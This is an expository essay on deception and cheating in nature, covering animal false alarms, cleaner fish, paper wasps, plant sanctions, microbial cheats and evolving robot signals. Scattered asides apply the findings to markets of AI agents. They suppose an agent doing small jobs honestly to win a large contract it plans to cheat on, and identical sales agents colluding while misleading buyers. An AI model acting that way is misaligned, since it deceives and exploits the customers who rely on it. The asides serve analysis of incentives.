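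In Batesian mimicry, a harmless species gains protection by resembling a dangerous one. In the United States, some harmless kingsnakes have coloured rings like those of venomous coral snakes. David Pfennig and colleagues tested this protection in 2001 by putting out model snakes and counting the attacks on them. Predators avoided ringed models only in areas where coral snakes live.

The calculation above suggests why. Where coral snakes are present, attacking one could be fatal, while avoiding ringed snakes only means missing some meals. A predator can therefore be better off leaving them all alone, even if most are harmless. Where there are no coral snakes, every ringed snake is safe to eat, so avoiding them has no benefit. Mimics can therefore lose their protection without predators learning to detect individual fakes.

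Botanists estimate that about a third of orchid species offer pollinators no nectar or other reward. Many look or smell like flowers that do, or like a female insect. All the flowers of such a species are false signals, but an insect may still visit many honest flowers for each false one. A wasted visit takes little time, so the insect does better to put up with a few than to avoid flowers. Still, orchid species that offer no reward usually produce fewer fruits than those that do.

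### Why published rates can mislead

Biologists tend to study deception where they have already noticed it. Wheeler began his experiment after observing that capuchins gave alarms much more often at feeding platforms than elsewhere. His results show what low-ranking monkeys do when others control a rich supply of bananas, and the rate of false alarms over an ordinary day in the forest is probably much lower. Likewise, we can't learn much about the average honesty of birds from the drongo alone.

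Researchers can also overcount or undercount false signals. They may call an alarm false because they failed to see a snake, or because the caller made an honest mistake. They may also miss a lie that fools them as well as the victim. Animals can deceive by staying silent too, for instance by not announcing food they have found. Wheeler thinks such withholding is probably more common than active deception because it is harder to detect, though some biologists dispute that failing to help others counts as cheating.

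Even a careful count can produce very different rates, depending on what the researcher divides it by. These figures all come from the same capuchin study:

| What the rate compares | Result |
|---|---|
| Observation periods that included a deceptive alarm | 5% |
| Urgent alarms that Wheeler classed as deceptive | 42% |
| The same, if calls by monkeys under attack are also deceptive | 68% |
| Deceptive alarms as a share of deceptive alarms and responses to possible threats | 86% |
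| Low-ranking monkeys observed at least 20 times that gave a deceptive alarm | 100% (8 of 8) |

Most of these capuchins lie occasionally, and they rarely have a real predator to report. A reader who saw only the first figure might wrongly conclude that capuchins are mostly honest, and one who saw only the last might wrongly conclude that the low-ranking ones are habitual liars.

Real predators are rare, which also explains much of the very high rate of false alarms in Siberian jays. If hawks visited ten times as often and neighbours lied no more than they do now, about 84 per cent of their alarms would be false, down from about 98 per cent. A high share of false alarms can therefore result from few predators as much as from frequent lying.

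The figures for fiddler crabs refer to individuals. A male with a regrown claw misleads every rival that judges him by it, just as a male bluegill sunfish that passes for a female misleads other males. A capuchin, however, can give a false warning and later a true one. The crabs' 7 per cent and the capuchins' 42 per cent therefore measure different things and do not show that capuchins are six times as dishonest.

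### What predicts a high rate of false signals

Taken at face value, the measured rates of false signalling run from 7 per cent of fiddler crabs in one population to about 98 per cent of hawk alarms given by neighbouring Siberian jays. They don't support a typical figure for animals, but the differences between cases form a rough pattern.

False signals are most common where a listener loses little by believing one but might die by ignoring a true one. Alarm calls are the clearest example. Fights are different because a crab that believes every threat gives up burrows it could have won, and it can test a rival it doubts by fighting him. This makes it harder for large numbers of bluffers to persist, though the 44 per cent in Backwell's study shows that they can still be common.

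The calculation sets an upper limit on lying, and the actual rate can be well below it. In fiddler crabs, the number of bluffers depends on how many males have lost a claw to a predator, a fight or a bad moult. An undamaged male may have nothing to gain by replacing a strong claw with a weak one. In capuchins, the rate of deception depends on how often low-ranking monkeys are next to food they can't take by force. A lack of such opportunities can keep deception rare even when victims would tolerate much more of it.

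Listeners can also lower the limit by distinguishing between situations or callers. If capuchins trust alarms in the forest but doubt them near bananas, lying becomes less rewarding where it is most tempting. Jays that trust former companions but doubt neighbours also make lying less rewarding, without having to judge each call. If listeners cannot distinguish between either callers or situations, liars benefit from the credibility of every honest caller.

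## Animal and plant experiments: partners that punish or leave cheats

Jays and capuchins protect themselves by ignoring calls they have reason to doubt. Some animals and plants can also reduce what a cheat gains by attacking it, leaving it or cutting off what it needs. Experimenters have tested whether this works by changing what happens after an animal or microbe cheats.

### Cleaner fish and their clients

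The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, which biologists call its clients. It prefers to eat the mucus that protects a client's skin, and biologists count this as cheating because it harms the client. Clients often jolt when bitten, so observers can use jolts to estimate how often a cleaner cheats. Most clients don't eat other fish, so they can't threaten to eat the cleaner. Of these, clients that live near only one cleaner usually chase it after a bite, while those that can reach several usually swim off and visit another next time.

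Bshary and Grutter (2005), in *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, tested whether these reactions improve the cleaner's behaviour. They used a plastic plate on a lever as the client, with prawn in place of mucus and a fish-flake mixture in place of parasites. All 24 cleaners preferred prawn, which made up 91 per cent of the first items they ate. The researchers then divided the cleaners into three groups of eight. In one group, nothing happened when a cleaner ate prawn. In another, the researchers withdrew the plate for a minute, and in the third they chased the cleaner with it for a second or two. In both these groups, eating a second piece of prawn ended the meal.

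After six training sessions, each cleaner fed from a plate that did not react. The control group's preference for prawn had grown stronger, but all eight cleaners in the chasing group and seven of the eight in the leaving group ate less prawn than before. Wild cleaners deal with clients more than 2,000 times a day, so they have plenty of chances to learn the same lesson.

The threat of leaving is probably weaker when a client badly needs cleaning. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* notes that a client with more parasites gains more by staying. Some cleaners cooperate without this threat. Caribbean cleaner gobies prefer parasites to mucus, according to *Lack of strategic service provisioning by Pederson's cleaner shrimp*, so they have little reason to bite a client unless parasites run short.

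### Better behaviour before an audience

Other clients often watch while a cleaner works. Bshary observed 28 cleaning stations in the Red Sea and found that arriving clients were most likely to invite a cleaner to inspect them if its last interaction had just ended peacefully, and least likely if it had just ended in conflict. If more than five seconds had passed, how the interaction ended made no difference. A cleaner's reputation lasted only a few seconds, but cleaners have so many clients that it can still affect their next meal.

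Bshary and Grutter, in *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism*, then tested whether cleaners would behave better to win a second client. They offered each cleaner two plates, each with two pieces of flake and two of prawn. For 12 cleaners, they removed both plates if the cleaner ate prawn from the first, as if the second client had seen the bite. These cleaners could eat at most three items if they took prawn from the first plate, but five if they ate only its flakes before moving to the second. For another 12 cleaners, they removed a plate only when the cleaner ate prawn from it.

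Cleaners with a "watching" second plate ate only flakes from the first in a median of 7 rounds out of 20, compared with 1.5 in the other group. So they learned to hold back, but only some of the time. The method has also been less reliable than these results suggest. In a four-month project in 2009, Bshary's group failed to reproduce results from earlier plate experiments.

In 2011 Ana Pinto and colleagues reported a test with real fish and no training. They filmed 15 pairs of cleaners and clients for ten minutes with another client visible in the next tank, and for ten minutes without one. The cleaners spent about as long on their clients either way, but the clients jolted less often when another fish was watching. A smaller share of the cleaners' mouth contacts caused jolts, so the cleaners were feeding more honestly, not just less.

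Pinto and colleagues also found that clients watching a cleaner avoided it if it had caused many jolts, but the number of jolts per minute of cleaning did not seem to matter. A cleaner that worked for longer caused more jolts in total, and watching clients avoided it more. This finding comes from only ten pairs of fish, but it shows how a reputation based on the number of complaints can penalise whoever does the most work.

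### Cleaners that exploit a good reputation

Bshary also found cleaners that seemed to use their reputation to deceive. He watched 47 adult cleaners for ten minutes each and picked out five that bit unusually often. He then observed these five for three hours each and 11 normal cleaners for four hours each. Clients that could choose between cleaners jolted 13 to 21 times per 100 seconds with the biters, compared with two or three times with the normal cleaners.

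The biters treated small resident fish differently. In about half of these interactions, they only stroked the client with their fins, which fish seem to like. A cleaner can't feed while doing this, and normal cleaners rarely spent a whole interaction on it. Small fish have little mucus to steal, but larger fish nearby may see a peaceful interaction and approach. After a biter had only stroked a client, its next interaction ended with a jolt 70 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent expected by chance.

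These cleaners apparently gave up a small meal to gain access to a larger one. An AI agent could similarly do small jobs well to win a large contract on which it planned to cheat. Customers would be harder to fool if they gave more weight to an agent's record on jobs of similar value.

Clients avoided biters more often than they avoided normal cleaners, so the trick did not fool every client. Bshary also did not show that biters eat or breed better than honest cleaners, and they may simply be hungry fish with no better option. Marta Soares and colleagues later found that injections of the stress hormone cortisol could induce the same behaviour, which suggests that biting is a temporary state rather than a fixed type.

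### Wasps with false badges

Partners punish cleaners that cheat on a service, and they can also punish false signals. In the northern United States, female paper wasps (*Polistes dominulus*) with wavier, more broken black spots on their faces tend to be better fighters. The pattern takes very little pigment, so making it isn't demanding enough by itself to keep weak wasps from having it.

Tibbetts and Dale (2004), in *A socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp*, proposed that rivals keep the wasps' facial badges honest. They altered wasps' faces with paint and staged contests between strangers. Winners were more aggressive toward losers with altered faces than toward losers with unaltered ones. Paint that preserved the natural pattern did not make fights worse, according to Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*, so the paint itself was not the cause.

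In *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, Tibbetts and Izzo (2010) suspected that wasps detect a false badge by comparing a rival's face with its behaviour. They painted some wasps to look stronger, gave some a hormone treatment that made them more dominant, and did both to others. Each wasp then spent two hours with an untreated rival of similar size, in 81 contests altogether.

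| Face | Behaviour | Attacks received | Ranking between the two wasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Normal | Usually stable |
| Looks stronger | Unchanged | More than normal | More likely to reverse |
| Unchanged | More dominant | Normal | More likely to remain unsettled |
| Looks stronger | More dominant | Normal | Usually stable |

Wasps with false badges received more attacks only when their behaviour didn't match the badge. A rival has reason to attack a wasp that looks strong but acts weak, because fighting on may win the rival a higher rank than trusting the badge would. The attack hurts the bluffer, but the attacker acts in its own interest. In short contests over small prizes, wasps trust the badge without testing it.

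The experiment can't show what would happen to a weak wasp that acted strong convincingly, because the hormone probably made wasps better at dominating rivals as well as changing how they behaved. Rivals that check only whether face and behaviour match might not detect a weak wasp if both signal strength.

The badge also doesn't seem to work everywhere. In southern Spain, *Clypeal patterning in the paper wasp Polistes dominulus* (2013) found no link between a wild female's facial pattern and her rank, survival or reproductive success. Branconi, Baracchi and colleagues ran two experiments with dummy wasps for *Testing the signal value of clypeal black patterning in an Italian population* (2018) and found that Italian females ignored the pattern.

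Differences between populations may explain the conflicting results. Tibbetts, Skaldina and colleagues (2011), in *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps*, compared six populations and found that facial patterns were least broken in Italy. Many queens in Italy and Spain have plain yellow faces, so rivals there can learn little from them. The American experiments are good evidence that punishment can make a false badge a disadvantage, but not that it does so throughout the species.

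### Plants that cut off their partners

Soybeans house bacteria called rhizobia in nodules, which are small swellings on their roots. The plant feeds the bacteria, and they turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. Converting nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could put into their own growth, so a strain that took the food and supplied no nitrogen might spread.

In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues tested how soybeans treat root bacteria that fail to supply nitrogen. They took a normally cooperative strain and replaced the air around it with argon and oxygen, so the bacteria had almost no nitrogen to convert. They did this to whole plants, to half of a root system and to single nodules. In all three cases, the bacteria that couldn't supply nitrogen reproduced only about half as much as the others. Measurements suggested that the plant was reducing their oxygen supply. All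 the bacteria belonged to the same strain, so genetic differences can't explain the result.

A penalty of this size would stop cheating unless the saved energy let a cheat more than double its reproduction. But a plant seems to respond to a nodule as a whole, so a cheat that shares one with cooperative bacteria may escape the penalty. Suppose cheating raises reproduction by 50 per cent when the plant doesn't react. A cheat then leaves 1.5 times as many descendants as an honest strain if it escapes and 0.75 times as many if it doesn't, so cheats spread if more than a third of them escape.

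Fig trees depend on wasps to pollinate them. A female wasp enters a fig, pollinates its flowers and lays eggs in some of them. In some species she collects pollen beforehand and spreads it deliberately, which takes time and energy. In others, pollen simply sticks to her body.

Charlotte Jandér and Allen Herre reported in 2010 on six pairs of fig and wasp species, comparing the offspring of wasps that carried pollen with those of wasps that did not. In pairs where the wasps pollinate deliberately, those without pollen left fewer surviving offspring, partly because trees dropped unpollinated figs with the young wasps still inside. Where pollen sticks to the wasps without any effort on their part, trees imposed no such penalty. In the wild, the researchers found pollen-free wasps only in species that pollinate deliberately, and more often where the tree's penalty was weak.

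Penalties that keep cheating down would produce this pattern. However, it comes from only a few species, which may differ in other ways, and a wasp without pollen may have failed to collect any by accident. The offspring comparison is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled which wasps carried pollen.

### What makes the penalties work

In each of these cases, the victim's response falls on the partner that cheated. A client feels the bite, a wasp meets its rival face to face, and a tree can drop one fig while keeping the rest. Soybeans are the least able to single out a cheat, because cheats may share a nodule with cooperative bacteria. For the same reason, a customer who hires several AI agents for one project may find it hard to penalise the right one if they can see only the finished work.

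The victim can also leave or withhold something, and loses little by doing so. A client with several cleaners in reach can visit another. A soybean can't leave its bacteria, but it saves resources by not supporting a useless nodule. Chasing a cleaner takes a client some effort, though the cleaner may serve it better next time. Victims can respond in these ways without understanding deception, as the soybean does.

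The plants' penalties also work without a reputation or a second meeting, because the plant holds back part of the reward until it has received the service. In the delegation game, a customer could likewise pay part of the fee only after checking the work. Cheating earns the agent 2 more than honest work, so a customer who detects it half the time would have to hold back more than 4. But a customer who falsely complains about good work keeps the money, whereas a tree that drops a pollinated fig loses its own seeds, so the customer may need to be accountable too.

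### Whether these partnerships contain real cheats

Some biologists doubt that cheating threatens such partnerships much. Emily Jones and colleagues argued in 2015 that a poor partner is a cheat only if it gains an advantage over others of its kind while leaving its victim worse off than other hosts or clients. They reviewed several of the best-studied partnerships and found many poor partners, but very little evidence that these reproduced more than good ones. A bacterial strain that supplies little nitrogen and also grows badly, for example, may just be defective.

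Megan Frederickson has also questioned the usual explanation for the penalties. Dropping unpollinated fruit benefits a plant whether or not any insect is cheating, because fruit without seeds wastes resources. The response may therefore be older than the partnership, and it doesn't prove that cheats once threatened to take over.

Defenders of the standard view can reply that successful cheats should be rare wherever penalties work, just as a low crime rate doesn't show that police are unnecessary. The fig experiment fits this reply, but whether its wasps count as cheats depends on the definition. A wasp that lays eggs without pollinating is a cheat in the sense of taking a benefit without contributing her share, but not by Jones and colleagues' definition if the tree's penalty leaves her with fewer offspring than honest wasps.

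The experiments also don't show whether cheats would spread. Kiers and colleagues prevented their bacteria from supplying nitrogen, which measured the penalty but not what a real cheat would gain by saving energy. Cleaner fish clearly prefer mucus, but nobody in these studies counted the offspring of biters and honest cleaners. Researchers need to compare the reproduction of cheats and cooperators both with and without the penalty, which is much easier with microbes because they can go through many generations in a few days.

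## Population studies: how cheats and cooperators coexist

Microbiologists can mix cheats and cooperators in a flask, let them multiply for days, and then count each type. Depending on the species and the conditions, the cheats settle at a stable share, take over, or take over and destroy the whole population.

### Yeast that share their sugar

Baker's yeast grows best on simple sugars such as glucose. It can also live on sucrose, or table sugar, by making an enzyme that splits sucrose into simple sugars near the cell wall. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, the cell that makes the enzyme captures only about 1 per cent of these simple sugars, and the rest drifts away to other cells. Making the enzyme takes energy, so a cell can cheat by making none and feeding on the sugar its neighbours release. Such cheats also exist outside the laboratory, and Meadows (2010),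 in *The Upside of Slackers*, puts them at about a tenth of yeast strains.

In 2009 Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden mixed producers with a cheat strain that lacked the gene for the enzyme. They started cultures with different proportions of the two and moved a sample of each to fresh sugar every day. Each strain spread where it was rare, and in most conditions the cultures converged on a stable mixture.

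To see why in a simplified case, suppose each producer makes 100 units of sugar, keeps 1 and shares the other 99 equally among all cells. A cell's growth rises with the square root of the sugar it gets, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. Making the enzyme lowers growth by 0.1.

| Share of producers | Sugar per cheat | Sugar per producer | Cheat's growth | Producer's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
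| Almost none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 10.9 | 3.15 | 3.20 |
| 25% | 24.75 | 25.75 | 4.97 | 4.97 |
| 50% | 49.5 | 50.5 | 7.04 | 7.01 |
| Almost all | 99 | 100 | 9.95 | 9.90 |

A producer surrounded by cheats is the only cell with much sugar, while a cheat surrounded by producers has nearly as much sugar as they do without the burden of making the enzyme. Selection is therefore frequency-dependent. Each type has the advantage when it is rare, so the mixture settles at about 25 per cent producers. If growth rose in direct proportion to sugar, the sugar a producer keeps would add the same amount of growth in every mixture, and one type would always win.

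Fewer producers survived when Gore and colleagues added glucose to the flask, or when they increased the burden of production by limiting a nutrient that only the producers needed. In the example, 10 free units of sugar per cell reduce the producers from 25 to 15 per cent, and about 25 free units eliminate them. Doubling the burden of making the enzyme reduces them to 6 per cent.

Ordinary yeast also makes less of the enzyme when glucose is plentiful. *Games microbes play*, a summary of a talk on the experiment, calls this the best strategy for the situation, because the cells then cooperate only when competing against cheats.

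A stable mixture can be a poor outcome for everyone. At the balance point in the example, all cells grow half as fast as they would if all were producers. But in real yeast, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) found that a mixture could outgrow a population of producers alone, as they report in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*. One reason is that yeast uses sugar wastefully when it has a lot, so some of the producers' work adds little.

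Cheats can also do harm that appears only in a crisis. Alvaro Sanchez and Gore tracked both the size and the make-up of yeast populations. When cells are sparse, there is little shared sugar, so the small amount that producers keep for themselves gives them an advantage. As producers multiply, sugar accumulates and cheats catch up, so the population spirals towards its balance point. According to Technology Networks' *Cheaters Lessen Colony Survival Under Stress in Yeast Experiment*, mixed colonies could persist with a high proportion of cheats but coped less well with a sudden shock than colonies of producers did. A market with many deceptive sellers could likewise look stable until demand falls.

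### When cheats take over

Cheats can outcompete cooperators even if they do worse as they become more common. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases molecules that capture iron, and any nearby cell with the right receptor can use them. In *Frequency Dependence and Cooperation*, Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues (2007) tested three pairs of strains, each with a producer and a cheat that could no longer make the main iron-capturing molecule. They mixed each pair in ratios from one cheat per thousand producers to a hundred cheats per producer, and grew the mixtures for a day in shaken vials.

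In all three pairs, cheats had a smaller advantage where they started out more common. Cultures that began with mostly cheats also ended up with only about a tenth as many cells as those that began with very few. The two findings are connected, because a culture with little iron soon stops growing, which gives its cheats less time to outgrow the producers. If cheats gain 10 per cent on producers in each hour of growth, their numbers relative to producers rise 2.6-fold over ten hours but only 21 per cent over two. Consistent with this, the starting ratio had less effect in cultures that the researchers stopped after six hours instead of 24.

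This mechanism slows cheats down but never reverses their advantage. In two of the three pairs, cheats were at least as fit as producers even when cheats were common. Ross-Gillespie and colleagues expect such cheats to take over eventually if there is little competition between groups. In the lungs of people with advanced cystic fibrosis, doctors often find strains that don't make these molecules.

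The advantage of cheating also depends on how much making the shared product slows a cell's growth. *Nutrient limitation determines the fitness of cheaters in bacterial siderophore cooperation* (Sexton and Schuster, 2017) found that cheats spread widely when carbon was scarce but not when phosphorus was. Cells build the shared product, an iron-capturing molecule, from carbon and nitrogen, so making it slows their growth only when either is scarce.

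In the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, cheats can take over a population and destroy it. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather in a mound. A small minority turn into hardy spores, and many of the others die. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes cheats that produce few spores on their own but more than their share in a mixed group. If such cheats double their numbers relative to cooperators in each cycle of starvation and regrowth, they rise from 1 per cent of the population to 56 per cent after seven cycles and 99 per cent after 14, when hardly any cooperators are left to start spore formation.

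Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer reported in 2003 that some of these cheats drove mixed populations to collapse, and even to extinction, within a few cycles. One population later recovered after a single mutation turned a cheat into a cooperator that left more survivors than either original strain, according to Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'*. The researchers called the new strain Phoenix. Its cheating ancestor could exploit the original cooperator but not Phoenix.

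Phoenix shows that a cheat's descendants can become cooperators again, and that cooperators can evolve resistance to cheating. But most of the mixed populations died out. A collapse lets a resistant cooperator spread only if the right mutation appears before the last cells die.

### Keeping the benefits among cooperators

The outcome can be very different if cooperators mostly benefit one another. Biologists measure this tendency with relatedness, r, which is how much more likely than chance an individual's neighbours are to share its type.

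In an example by Ross-Gillespie and colleagues, making a shared product halves a cell's growth, which is otherwise proportional to how much of the product it can reach. A fraction r of its supply comes from its own type and the rest from the population at large. If q is the share of producers, a cheat's growth is (1 − r)q and a producer's is half of r + (1 − r)q. These are equal when:

q = r / (1 − r)

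When relatedness (r) is zero, cheats take over. At r = 0.25, a third of the population are producers, and at r = 0.5 or above, producers take over. Limited movement can raise r by keeping cells near their own offspring. Growing Gore's yeast in a spatially structured environment always helped producers, although theorists had predicted that it might sometimes hurt them.

Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling showed in 2004 that relatedness alone is not enough to favour cooperation. They grew populations of *Pseudomonas*, each divided among 12 tubes and starting with equal numbers of producers and cheats. In some populations they started each tube from a single type, while in others they mixed the two. To vary how the tubes competed, they pooled all 12 tubes in half of the populations before choosing cells for the next round, so a tube that had grown more cells contributed more.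 In the other half, each tube contributed the same number of cells.

After about 42 generations, producers had become more common in only one arrangement, where each tube started from a single type and more productive tubes contributed more to the next round. Cheats had become more common in two of the other three. Separating producers from cheats lets producers grow faster, but this doesn't help them spread if every tube contributes equally to the next round.

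Relatedness seems to matter in the wild too. Social amoebae also gather when they starve, and some die to form a stalk that supports the others. In *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba* (2007), Gilbert, Foster and Queller concluded that cells in wild groups are related closely enough to keep the most destructive cheats from spreading.

Cooperators can also make their product harder for others to use. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* reports that producers spread in a yeast population when they kept more of the sugar for themselves. In *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron*, Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues (2017) found cheats living alongside producers in many natural communities of soil and pond bacteria. The producers released different versions of the iron-capturing molecule,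 each of which needs a matching receptor. Cheats carried genes for several receptors, so both sides seem to be evolving in response to each other.

In another bacterium, *Burkholderia cenocepacia*, the genes for making such a molecule are linked to the gene for its receptor. Because of this link, mutants that stop making the molecule also can't use molecules made by other cells, as Sathe, Mathew and colleagues (2019) found in *Genetic architecture constrains exploitation of siderophore cooperation in the bacterium Burkholderia cenocepacia*. Frank's theory of conscience relied on a similar link between honest conduct and its visible signs.

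Some microbes attack cheats, much as soybeans penalise bacteria that supply no nitrogen. *Pseudomonas* cooperators release cyanide, and the cheats can't make the enzyme that breaks it down, according to *The Limits of Our Explanation*. The paper also describes an experiment by Manhes and Velicer in which *Myxococcus* cooperators evolved the ability to suppress a cheat after meeting it repeatedly. The researchers let only the cooperators evolve, according to Infection Control Today's *Policing stops cheaters dominating groups cooperative bacteria*. If the cheat could also have evolved, it might have evolved a defence.

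### Sunfish that steal fertilisations

Coexistence is harder to study in animals because their generations are longer. In the bluegill sunfish, a well-known case, some males wait until they are seven to breed, then build nests, attract females and guard the eggs. Others mature at two and fertilise eggs in those nests without caring for the young. Gross and Charnov, in *Alternative male life histories in bluegill sunfish*, describe how these cuckolders sneak into nests when young and later imitate females to get past the owner.

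Cuckolders cannot replace the males they deceive, because they depend on those males' nests. If a fifth of young males become cuckolders, cuckolding and nesting are equally successful when cuckolders father a fifth of the offspring. Gross and Charnov's model predicts this balance, but their preliminary test agreed with it only qualitatively. Males of intermediate size do badly because they are too small to defend a nest and too large to sneak into one, which helps explain why there are two distinct types.

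*Alternative reproductive tactics and life history* (2010) says only that frequency-dependent selection is "thought" to set the numbers of cuckolders and nest owners. Gross had earlier analysed them, in *Sneakers, satellites and parentals*, as a stable mixture of equally successful strategies. But Gross (1996) concluded that nobody had found such a mixture in nature, and that nearly all alternatives of this kind depend on the male's condition or status. A male that grows up unable to win a nest may do better as a cuckolder than he would by competing for one, but still do worse than a nest owner. The sunfish are therefore good evidence that cheats depend on the males they exploit, but weaker evidence that the two types do equally well.

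### Robots that evolve signals

Researchers can control relatedness and selection more precisely with robots. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated robots that searched an arena for food. Food and poison both gave off red light, and robots could tell them apart only at close range. A robot gained a point for each moment at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that others could see. At most eight of the ten robots in a colony could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food could lose its place.

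Each population had 100 colonies of ten robots. A small neural network controlled each robot, and the first generation's networks were random. The researchers filled each colony with either ten identical robots or ten unrelated ones. For 500 generations, they copied either the best individuals or all the robots in the best colonies, with some mutation and mixing of their artificial genes. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times.

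| | Best individuals copied | Best colonies copied |
|---|---|---|
| Identical robots | Informative signals | Informative signals |
| Unrelated robots | Misleading signals | Informative signals |

Colonies with informative signals collected more food than similar colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled, and colonies with misleading signals collected less. Either relatedness or selection of whole colonies was enough to prevent deception, which evolved only when both were missing.

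Misleading robots lit up far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 runs the others were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction evolved early, when robots flashed at random. Robots that had found food stayed there, so blue light was brightest near food and following it helped other robots find food. Later robots exploited this response by drawing competitors elsewhere. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations but did not disappear.

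Honest colonies did not always evolve the best signal. In 12 of the 20 runs where identical robots were selected as whole colonies, the robots lit up near food and scored 260 on average. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison and scored 197. None of these runs switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations, because a robot that changed its signal alone would have misled its own colony.

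In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) looked more closely at unrelated robots selected individually. They measured how well blue light indicated the direction of food, on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure rose to 0.12 by generation 16 as robots gathered at the food, then fell sharply as they evolved to keep their lights off there.

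But the robots never concealed the food completely. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent never lit up near it, while 11.2 per cent lit up there more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues explain that as fewer robots light up near food, light becomes a poorer guide to it. Other robots then pay less attention to light, so a robot that lights up near food loses less to competitors. Selection against lighting up becomes too weak to remove the new mutations that cause it.

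Cutting the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through the experiment reduced the robots' use of lights near food by a third. It did not reduce the information available to other robots, because more robots were now at the food and their combined light still revealed its location.

### From microbes and robots to AI agents

Developers of AI agents can reward each agent for its own results or reward a team for its joint results. A similar choice separated honest robots from deceptive ones. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* states that a swarm does its users' task better when each robot's interest matches the group's. The results from bacteria in tubes suggest that rewarding teamwork has little effect on which agents spread unless better teams also win more business.

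High relatedness kept identical robots honest with one another. Many AI agents are also copies of the same model, but their customers are not, so a group of identical sales agents could share accurate information among themselves while misleading every buyer. High relatedness could even make such collusion easier. Copies may also work for rival owners who give them conflicting instructions.

Applied to AI agents, the yeast result is about how much of the benefit of its work an honest agent keeps. If good work mainly raises customers' trust in AI agents in general, cheats share that trust without earning it. An agent whose work also builds a record under its own name keeps more of the benefit, like a yeast cell that captures more of its sugar. Even a small private benefit can keep some honest agents in a market full of cheats, but only if it exceeds the extra cost of honest work when honest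 work is scarce.

The speed and pattern of change are less likely to carry over to AI agents. Microbes and robots changed through random mutations that spread over many generations, whereas a developer can alter every copy of an agent in one update. A market dominated by a few models could therefore jump from mostly honest to mostly deceptive, or back, without settling at a stable mixture. A developer can also restore an earlier version after a collapse, whereas the bacteria's recovery depended on a chance mutation.

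The robots also had no way to recognise individuals or remember which one had misled them with a false light, so they could not avoid that robot or warn the others. Buyers of AI services can often do both, so the robot experiments are most relevant to markets where agents are anonymous or change their names easily.

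## Comparative studies: whether intelligence favours deceivers or detectors

The robots could not remember which of their neighbours had misled them. Clever animals often can, which should make them harder to deceive, but the same abilities may also make them better deceivers. Biologists have compared species to find out which effect is stronger. Their data mostly show how often animals deceive each other and include little on how often the victims notice, so the evidence on detection comes mainly from studies of birds' eggs and human lies.

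### Machiavellian intelligence

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, in *The social function of intellect* (1976), asked why apes are so much cleverer than their daily lives seem to require. He had watched wild gorillas do little but eat, sleep and play, and chimpanzees seem to learn tool use by trial and error or by copying each other. He found his answer while looking at a group of monkeys in a bare cage, with only each other to occupy them. A rival reacts to what an animal does, so outwitting it takes planning, as in chess. If clever animals have more offspring, the next generation faces cleverer rivals, a process Humphrey compared to a ratchet. He expected it to stop when intelligence became a burden, for instance because social disputes took up too much time.

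In 1988 Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed this idea into the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which holds that primates evolved large brains by competing to manipulate one another. They also asked primatologists for examples of tactical deception, in which an animal uses a normal behaviour in a way that another is likely to misread, to its own advantage. In a well-known case, a young baboon saw an adult dig up a root and screamed as if she had attacked him. His mother chased the adult away, and he ate the root. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* points out that such a trick need not involve insight into the victim's beliefs.

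Byrne and Nadia Corp used such reports to test the hypothesis in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004). The neocortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain, is responsible for much of its learning and reasoning. According to Zimmer's *Machiavellian Monkeys* (2004), their sample had 18 species from all the main branches of the primates. Species that biologists watch more produce more reports, so Byrne and Corp corrected for observers' effort. Species with a larger neocortex still deceived more. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect.

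Byrne's explanation, in the University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* (2004), is that a deceiver has to learn quickly about many individuals, their relatives and their past quarrels. But the correction for effort cannot remove every bias, because an observer who expects chimpanzees to be cunning may see a trick in behaviour they would overlook in a lemur.

### Fruit or company

The hypothesis is also meant to explain why primates have large brains, and that part has met more resistance. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, found that fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters after accounting for body size and ancestry, and that several measures of social life did not predict brain size. They had data on more than 140 species, while earlier studies had used at most 43, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *What really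 made primate brains so big*. Fruit is scattered, ripens at different times and often needs peeling, so finding and eating it may take more thought than eating leaves. It also supplies more energy for a large brain.

The earlier evidence for social explanations had been shaky. DeCasien recounts in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that two studies claimed to support the same social hypothesis, although one had found the largest brains in monogamous species and the other in species where both sexes have several mates.

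Later studies have again found a role for social life, though not always as the main factor. *Why big brains?* reported that all its best models of primate brain size included diet, and it found some support for two measures of sociality. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, objected that the usual method assumes brains adapt instantly when a species changes its diet or social life. They allowed for slow adaptation in 128 species and found that both factors mattered. Diet, mating system and group size together explained 31 per cent of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain.

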